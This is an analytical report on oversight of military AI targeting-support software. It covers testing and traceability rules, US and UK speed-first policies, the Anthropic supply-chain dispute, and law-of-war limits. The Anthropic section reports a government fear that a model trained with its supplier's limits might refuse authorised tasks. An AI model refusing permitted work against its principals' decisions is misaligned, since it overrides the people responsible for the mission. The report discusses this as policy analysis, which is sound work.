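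This substitute lets an investigator trace a missed launcher to a gap in the data, but it is weaker than the original chain. A team has to rely largely on test results to show that data and training meet the intent of a requirement, so at the lowest level this view depends on the same evidence as the view that puts testing first. The substitute also does not explain why the model gave one particular lorry a score of 0.91. The ministry treats the lost traceability as an added risk, and for systems of major risk or above it wants the argument for choosing AI over another approach to be recorded and agreed.

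Only the learned models prevent a recommendation from being traced back to its sources. The eight-year-old depot entry is handled by the decision pipeline's ordinary software, so an opaque detector does not justify a screen that hides a record's date.

Traceability is harder to achieve with bought-in language models. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) lists dependence on third-party pre-trained models and datasets among the ways AI differs from conventional software. JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all training and test data, including third-party data. A team cannot do this if the supplier withholds its training text. Where a supplier builds on third-party software or data, the ministry must demand a compelling argument that this has not undermined confidence in the result, so a written argument may have to replace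 the missing records.

British practice is still some way behind the directive. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes responsible AI in the department as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI.

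### What standards bodies add

Standards bodies have provided definitions and methods, but no threshold that a military buyer could write into a contract. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A list of factors would satisfy that definition even if it didn't show how the model used them.

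ISO (2025) published the first edition of a fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September. It describes methods for meeting the explainability needs of different groups, including industry and policymakers. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or members are not ready to agree on a full standard. A defence ministry could use its methods but would have to decide for itself how good an explanation needs to be.

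The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021 as voluntary guidance. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Users should be able to understand this explanation. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended or when its confidence is high enough. Understandability and accuracy can conflict. An explanation such as "it has a launcher's roof" is easy to understand but may not be how the system chose the label, and an officer cannot use an accurate account of thousands of weights. The fourth principle may be the most useful in a headquarters, because an officer who is warned that the detector was not trained on images with snow knows which label to doubt.

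*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by a European Defence Agency working group, proposes to measure explainability by how well a piece of information answers a set list of questions. It defines traceability as the ability to track data and events from development until a system leaves service. Its suggested measures for traceability are mostly activities, such as keeping logs, documenting each phase and holding audits. A buyer could confirm that a supplier had done all of this and still not know whether the logs were any good. A more direct test would be to pick 50 old recommendations at random, ask an investigator to reconstruct them, and count the successes.

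NATO planned to go further by creating a certification standard for responsible AI. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on the standard in February 2023 and aimed to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024 the British directive still described the standard as in development. The board's mandate commits NATO's own bodies to comply with the standard "once issued", but NATO does not appear to have issued it. Until it does, project owners periodically assess themselves against NATO's principles, while member states may choose whether to use the board's tools. American officials helped to write a NATO version of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, but Breaking Defense reports that the NATO version is not public.

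NATO is developing a quality "badge" for counter-drone systems and other defence technology. According to the UK Defence Journal, it chose a badge because formal certification would be too slow. The badge is separate from the AI standard, but the same reasoning would count against any burdensome certification of decision-support software.

### Engineering discipline and the objection of speed

Armed forces develop conventional weapons through systems engineering, a process that sets requirements, reviews and tests from planning to retirement. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that decision-support systems for targeting have not gone through this process. They reason that a failure in such a system can kill people just as a faulty weapon can, so it needs the same layered checks. Instead, they say, militaries have adopted technology companies' habit of releasing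 products early and fixing errors with updates, though an update comes too late for people killed because a system misidentified their vehicle.

Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, a lawyer, also describe how a system can escape legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Operators' experiments shifted Maven from video analysis towards targeting, and a review of the original tool would not have covered the later use. Assaad and Dorsey want legal obligations included in planning from the start, explainability and auditing requirements built into the design, and reviews repeated as a system changes. In their view, black-box models whose reasoning nobody can examine are ill-suited to military decisions.

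Their evidence that developers skip the engineering comes largely from reports of civilian harm in Gaza, which describe results more than how the software was built. They also concede that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and they place more of the blame on how the military used them, which better engineering alone would not have fixed. The GAO's small survey of Pentagon projects found mismatched requirements, which gives their claim about developers some support from outside Gaza.

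The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that the directive does not specify which model updates are "substantial" enough to need new validation, or how often testers should re-examine a retrained model. Applying the directive to advisory systems would leave the same gaps.

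The main reply to Assaad and Dorsey is that the old discipline is too slow. If a supplier updated its software every week and a full review took 12 weeks, troops would always use a version about 12 updates old. Delay can also make a system less safe. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into use as data, enemies and conditions change. It adds that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so it buys AI under procurement assumptions made for hardware. The British Army's statement for *Laying the Groundwork* also asks for governance that is not "overly bureaucratic".

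Assaad and Dorsey accept that testing methods need to change for AI but deny that this makes the whole discipline obsolete. Good traceability can speed up updates to ordinary software. If engineers change the ranking formula, they can use the links to find which requirements it affects and which tests to repeat, and they can leave the map software alone. Retraining the detector may change every weight at once, so testers can't use links to narrow the search and have to repeat the whole set of tests. Because the chain is broken there, frequent updates are hardest to check in the components that are also hardest to explain.

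Others argue that clear requirements save time. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes slow adoption in the US military partly to uncertainty about requirements and testing, and presents clear, consistent requirements as the main way to speed it up. The British ministry reports that JSP 936 has given project teams more confidence to proceed. Neither source compares delivery times with and without such rules, so the time saving is plausible but unmeasured. Some record-keeping can be automated. The white paper on civilian research points to the Evidential Tool Bus, a certification framework that produces a new timestamped record whenever engineers patch a system.

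The speed objection is therefore stronger against one long approval before release than against keeping records, which software can do with every update. Trials with operators are harder to shorten, because officers need time to learn how a new detector fails. If a different one arrives each week, they may have no experience of its weak points, even if its version is fully recorded.

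## The view that systems should be fielded fast under command responsibility

People who want to field systems quickly argue that an officer who has no detector and must search the drone video by eye is usually worse off than one who gets a new detector every week and may never learn its weak points. They also argue that testers rarely count the harm done by waiting.

Suppose 100 enemy missile launchers come within range each month, and staff find 60 of them unaided but would find 70 with new software. An extra year of testing leaves 120 launchers undetected that the software would have found, and some of them will fire on the commander's troops. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," when he announced an overhaul of weapons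 buying in November 2025. In other words, he would accept buying some systems that disappoint so that troops are not left without ones that work.

Field use also reveals faults that trials miss, because testers have to guess what an enemy will do. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under market awnings, operators may notice within days that the detector has stopped finding them, and engineers can start on a fix. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggests giving units their own qualified testers, because updates cannot always go back to a central facility "in the heat of war".

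In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite this as a warning against fielding automated systems before anyone has worked out how they fail. But they also say that the Patriot had been tested for decades. The case therefore supports the claim that combat exposes faults that trials miss, and it shows that people can die when faults are found that way.

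The third argument is that commanders already answer for every decision. They act on reports from scouts, informants and tired analysts, and they can't shift the blame to those sources afterwards. On this view, extra reviews can blur responsibility, because an officer can blame the office that approved the software. According to Military Times, Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon had plenty of principles but often too little clarity about who was responsible for what.

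The argument about delay holds only if the software improves on what staff can do without it. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. These are the latest public figures, and today's software may be much better. Speed can also make up for some errors. If analysts label 100 objects in the time the software labels 1,000, then at those rates the analysts get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Whether the headquarters gains depends on how many of the 400 errors staff catch before anyone acts on them.

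Learning from use requires somebody to find out what the target really was. After the hypothetical strike on the lorry, a drone might film a burnt-out vehicle and staff might record it as a destroyed launcher, so the unit would count the detector's mistake as a success.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) turned these arguments into orders on 9 January, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy based on the premise that "speed wins". The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who must show progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for decision support, from campaign planning to striking targets. Another, GenAI.mil, offers leading commercial models to three million civilian and military staff.

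The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with security authorisation, contracting and hiring. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive much of it, but it could not waive tests that Congress has written into law. It would be fairer to hold a commander responsible for using a system if it came with a list of the tests the board had waived, but the strategy does not require such a list.

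Hegseth wants troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, because models improve so quickly that troops shouldn't have to use versions that are months or years old. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, so a six-month review could leave troops using the less accurate model for longer. But a headquarters won't know whether the new model makes fewer mistakes on military tasks until somebody has compared the two.

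Under the published strategy, officials are to judge the effort by how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. The strategy does not require a count of wrong recommendations, though officials could include one in their measure of mission effect. A headquarters that accepted every recommendation without reading it would score very well on usage.

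The strategy redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department must avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and use models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. This passage does not cover testing, traceability or what operators need to understand. It does not repeal the 2020 principles, but Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

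In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the new contract wording to clash with the safety limits that AI companies commonly place on their products. The firm also expects the department's related data reforms to increase demand for logs and provenance records, so parts of the speed agenda may help people who want traceable recommendations.

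### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sets a similar policy for all national security agencies. It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under adaptation, they tailor commercial or open-source products to their needs, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out. Assurance requires them to test systems and ensure that these are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", terms that the memorandum defines individually.

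| Term | Definition in the memorandum | What it could mean for the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds launchers in the desert |
| Robust | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions | It still finds a useful share of launchers in snow |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can make it more cautious about crane lorries |
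| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action | Staff can see its errors rising and switch it off |

This definition of robustness covers more than the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which confined testing to defined uses. However, Trump did not say how well a system must perform outside its intended conditions, and the published text does not require explainability or traceability.

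The memorandum's accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and breaches of privacy, but it has no rule about a wrong recommendation to strike. A commander's duty to answer for such a recommendation comes from existing military law and practice, which the memorandum invokes only in general terms as an "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

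In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees the memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks it keeps more of the Biden policy it replaced than it changes. He welcomes its emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and calls the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights "lip service".

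The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The rule on changes makes engineering sense because a silent update would make earlier test results out of date. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval before making a material change to fix it, so the speed of approval matters.

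### The dispute with Anthropic

The vendor clause followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most capable available) on classified government networks. Central Command used Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign.

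In September 2025 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, The Vanguard USA's account of the company's court petition, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither remaining restriction would have stopped Claude from advising a human commander about targets.

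The two sides did not reach an agreement. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

The government argues that the department, not a supplier, decides which lawful missions to carry out. It feared that a company could train its own limits into a model, which might then refuse a task that commanders considered necessary and authorised. Anthropic replies that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors and that the designation was retaliation for its statements on AI safety. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond.

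Two courts have reached different results, partly because the two laws are worded differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge held that it did not apply to a company enforcing contract terms in good faith. She also found that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

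On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

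Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could also cover any developer that can send out a software update.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

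Kane and Chaudhry see problems with letting a private company set such policy. They also argue that the government has a weaker claim to be the sole judge of proper use while it cannot adequately evaluate what it buys. They say the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May, without a matching increase in its capacity to test their models. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, which would at least put the decision in a public law instead of a contract negotiation.

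### Britain's plan for faster evaluation

British defence leaders make a similar case for speed. The defence secretary and four senior colleagues told staff in a letter of 10 June 2026 that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They cited Ukraine's experience and announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. Two of the taskforce's four areas, combining intelligence from many sources and automating parts of planning, are decision support.

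The leaders aim to make frontier models available as soon as possible at every classification level, but they set no 30-day target and do not propose a board to waive requirements. They want to make testing itself faster, so the ministry will explore ways with the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

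If that worked, it would remove much of the conflict between speed and testing. It is much more ambitious than the task-by-task AI Model Arena, but the ministry has so far promised only to explore it. The general requirements of JSP 936 still apply.

The letter also calls for a move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". That shift could help an office that ignores a good drafting tool, but an officer reading target recommendations still needs some scepticism, especially when they rest on old records or involve unfamiliar conditions.

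### Fewer independent testers

As the Pentagon sped up purchases, it also shrank the office that independently oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut functions that a review had judged "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory", according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The military services kept their own test teams.

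GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Military Times puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or ended. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on one fast-track buying route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

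The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It also concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not confirm any case of this.

On 30 July the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual test reports. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The risk is plausible, and authorised people with a military access card can still read the reports. But outside researchers have lost one of their main sources on how well weapons work, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths.

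Kane and Chaudhry say that Memorandum 11 requires assurance without naming an office to provide it or directing money to it. They are right about the money, but the memorandum is more specific about the office than they suggest. In it, Trump told the director of national intelligence and the war secretary, acting through the NSA's director, to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. However, the memorandum does not specify who will run the tests on each new model, and the methods are to be public only "where appropriate".

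The understaffed Responsible AI Division is the obvious candidate apart from the test office. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because officials had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

The department has agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, ExecutiveGov reports. But officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill vacant posts during the AI office's restructuring. That office used to report directly to the deputy secretary and now comes under the department's chief technology officer. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets it deliver systems faster. His reply addresses the fear that the move would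 sideline AI work, but not the shortage of testers.

Kane and Chaudhry also want faster adoption, but they would relax only one of two kinds of approval. Security authorisation, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, can take 12 to 18 months. A supplier may have replaced the model several times by then, so they would make provisional approval the default and keep monitoring the software. They would not relax a separate evaluation of whether the system does what its supplier claims, and they would keep a model out of targeting until it had shown its accuracy against human analysts.

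This addresses delay better than waiving both checks, though it still needs testers the department lacks. Waivers have not guaranteed speed either. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects.

### What Congress has required

Congress has asked for both speed and checks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the defence authorisation act for 2026 provided for a testing sandbox (a controlled environment for trying out software), a team to evaluate AI models, and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. All three deadlines had passed by mid-August, but the department had set up none of them. The act also ordered a defence AI institute at a university, but the institute's mandate is research and training, not regular testing of the department's models.

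Lawmakers still complain about slow buying. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military acquires innovative technology. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has. If they are right, removing more rules may speed up buying less than assumed in the strategy.

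On 22 July the House passed an authorisation bill for 2027 that would create a program to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such a program could help the military learn more reliably from using these systems. If one unit found that awnings fooled its launcher detector, every other unit with the same model could learn of it. The program would still depend on operators recognising and reporting errors.

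The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would standardise security authorisation across the services, which could spare suppliers from repeating the same review for each one. The full Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's version, as the full Senate had not passed one.

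## The view that some decisions should not rest on opaque advice

The House's incident program would warn other units about a faulty detector only after it had failed somewhere, perhaps in a strike that killed people. Some lawyers, researchers and humanitarian organisations would rather set limits beforehand. They object to letting advice that nobody can examine determine whom or what to attack, but have little objection to software that searches drone video or plans fuel deliveries.

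Their argument starts from the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. It also prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, contains similar rules. What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, so an officer whose troops are under rocket fire can do less checking than one planning a strike for next week.

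In the case of the lorry beside the warehouse, the officer has to decide whether it is a launcher, how many civilians the strike would probably kill, and whether that would be too many. Testers can measure how well a model recognises launchers, and perhaps how well it predicts casualties, but not how well it judges whether the deaths would be too many, because no training data contain the right answer. A strike expected to kill three civilians might be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but the same expected deaths might be excessive if it has broken down and is waiting for parts.

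Even if the officer makes that last judgement alone, it depends on the software's numbers. Suppose the software assumes that warehouses are empty at night and predicts no deaths. The officer approves the strike in good faith, but would have refused if they had known that a night shift was inside. The officer was formally in charge, but the decision depended on an assumption they could not see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Nadibaidze and colleagues have a similar concern about the word "support", because some of these systems seem to diminish the human role.

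Human staff also make hidden assumptions, but a commander can ask an analyst whether the estimate includes the night shift, and the analyst can check. With an opaque model, the commander may not know there is anything to ask.

### The Red Cross analysis

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of military decision-support systems from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published it in 2024 alongside its own observations. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations in an attack and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. They may consider the software's output, but a technical indicator can't replace the judgement that a person or object is a lawful target.

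Some of the problems it identifies lie in the system itself. They include unpredictable failures, enemy deception and the system's assumptions about the people in a scene. These assumptions multiply as the system's tasks become more complex. A model that assumes anyone with a rifle is a fighter, for instance, would endanger police officers who carry weapons legitimately.

Other problems concern the user, who may be willing to examine a recommendation but unable to. The ICRC argues that to make a lawful decision on the use of force, the user needs some means of assessing what the system can and cannot do in that context. Holland Michel finds "inherent obstacles" to this, which grow as systems become more complex and take on tasks that are harder to define mathematically. These points support a stricter conclusion than the ICRC states. If a lawful decision requires an assessment that the user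 cannot make, the user should not rely on the system for that decision, however well it performed in trials.

A further difficulty is that one program may now do work that several people used to do and check separately. Suppose a recommendation takes five steps, from finding a vehicle to estimating civilian harm, and each step goes wrong in 2 of 100 cases. About 10 of every 100 recommendations will contain an error. If a person checks each step and catches half the errors, about 5 faulty recommendations remain. If software does all five steps, a single officer who sees only the finished recommendation would have to catch half the faulty ones to do equally well. The ICRC calls this danger a "rubber stamp" trap and expects automation bias to make it worse, especially when the output fits what the officer already believed.

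The officer may also have less time. Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut some target searches from hours to minutes, and some shorter processes from minutes to seconds. The ICRC replies that slowing down can save civilians, and points to US Army guidance on "tactical patience", which means waiting and watching before an attack.

The ICRC advises particular caution with tools that recommend courses of action or make predictions. It wants militaries to design and use systems so that people can:

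- understand and challenge the output, including its assumptions and uncertainties
- check it against another source of information
- take enough time to deliberate
- disregard it when they see fit

The ICRC adds that relying on a single output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. These restrictions limit how machine learning is used but do not ban it. The ICRC does not specify how many minutes of review are enough or how much an officer must understand, so each military would have to turn the advice into orders. For example, a commander might require a second source with a separate origin and 20 minutes of review, except when troops are under fire.

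### The gap in Directive 3000.09

American policy has a strict approval process for autonomous weapons, but it does not cover software that only advises. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, except for some defensive and non-lethal types. The officials verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the officials' review for urgent military need.

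The same launcher model could receive three different treatments, depending on the product that contains it.

| Product containing the model | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and strikes launchers by itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A missile system that points out launchers to an operator, who selects one | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
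| Headquarters software that recommends launchers to a commander | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

A semi-autonomous weapon still needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Headquarters software can be exempt even from these requirements, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Other rules still apply to it, including the law of war and the department's manual on operational testing. But the directive does not require senior officials to agree, before troops receive the software, that it is fit to recommend targets.

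The lighter treatment makes sense if the operator really chooses the target. The department defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". If software picks one lorry out of 1,000 vehicles and an officer approves it a minute later, it is debatable which of them identified the target. The case for the exemption is weakest when the officer has the least time and information.

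Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to advisory systems. They want the department to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target, and to require legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". Operators would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. That would be hard at 1,000 recommendations an hour, so the department would have to accept fewer recommendations or find many more reviewers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain, which covers the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would remove the distinction that creates the gap, but officials would have to decide which of a headquarters' many programs belong to the chain.

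In June 2026, Trump gave the department a chance to make such changes. His memorandum on national security AI required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to be in force.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official told reporters that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command. That statement does not specify what those people must know before they approve a strike.

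The Senate committee's stalled defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what that judgement would look like. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, is fairly relaxed about the update because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should write the human role into law.

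The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision the department approved in April 2026 without releasing it. The planners foresee systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them today. They acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supply none. The department says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that role shrinks to monitoring, a person would have to notice a bad action and stop it in time, which is harder than declining to start it.

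### What governments have agreed

Several international texts cover advisory systems as well as weapons, but none is legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Those states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, including uses other than weapons, and that training should reduce the risk of automation bias. Software that recommends targets would seem to be a high-consequence use, but it can go without senior review under the Pentagon's directive.

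A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. Support fell at the third summit. RSIS (2026), a graduate school in Singapore, counted more than 50 endorsements for the Hague text, more than 60 for the Seoul text and 40 for the A Coruña text. A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China endorsed that text, and RSIS is unsure whether there will be another summit.

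The A Coruña text's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing, and training for people who operate military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so outsiders may struggle to tell who is keeping the commitments.

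The UN General Assembly affirmed in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI capabilities and the systems they enable. That wording covers target recommenders as well as missiles. The United States voted for the resolution. The UN secretary-general then published a first report on military AI in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

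In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks on the subject. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as opponents. American diplomats objected that the resolution might lead towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

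States and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to exchange views on military AI, not to negotiate rules. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to send a factual summary to the General Assembly's disarmament committee for its autumn session. Governments have agreed that the law covers advisory systems, but not on which decisions should be made without them.

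### The reply that people also make mistakes

Restricting software does not protect civilians if the people who replace it do worse. In August 2021, American forces tracked a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, far longer than the officer in the lorry example had, and still mistook its driver for a bomber. Their missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. After a review, the Air Force attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, among other causes.

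Better information could prevent some such errors. Software might spot children near a car, or flag an old database entry before a strike like the one on a girls' school in Iran, which NOTUS links to reportedly outdated data. Software could also help after staff have identified the right target. In a scenario by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target is about to move and the only available munition has a larger blast radius. The system recalculates the expected civilian harm, so the commander and a military lawyer can weigh it against the chance that the target escapes.

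The law partly supports this reply. Commanders must assess the information available to them, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed software may help them do so. A commander who ignored a credible warning that a warehouse was full of workers could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

The argument that AI advice reduces civilian harm is much stronger than the evidence for it. The White House memorandum says that AI can make operations more precise and so minimise such harm, but gives no figures. The governments at REAIM say that military AI can improve civilian protection "when appropriately applied", which describes only a possibility. The Army's 2024 evaluations are evidence against the claim, because Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts, but they are old and did not measure civilian harm. No public comparison of civilian deaths in similar operations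 with and without such software seems to exist.

A useful comparison would have to count strikes as well as error rates. Suppose a headquarters without the software makes 50 strikes a day and 8 per cent hit the wrong target, which is 4 mistakes. With the software it makes 300 strikes and 4 per cent hit the wrong target, which is 12 mistakes. Each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target, but the headquarters makes three times as many mistakes a day.

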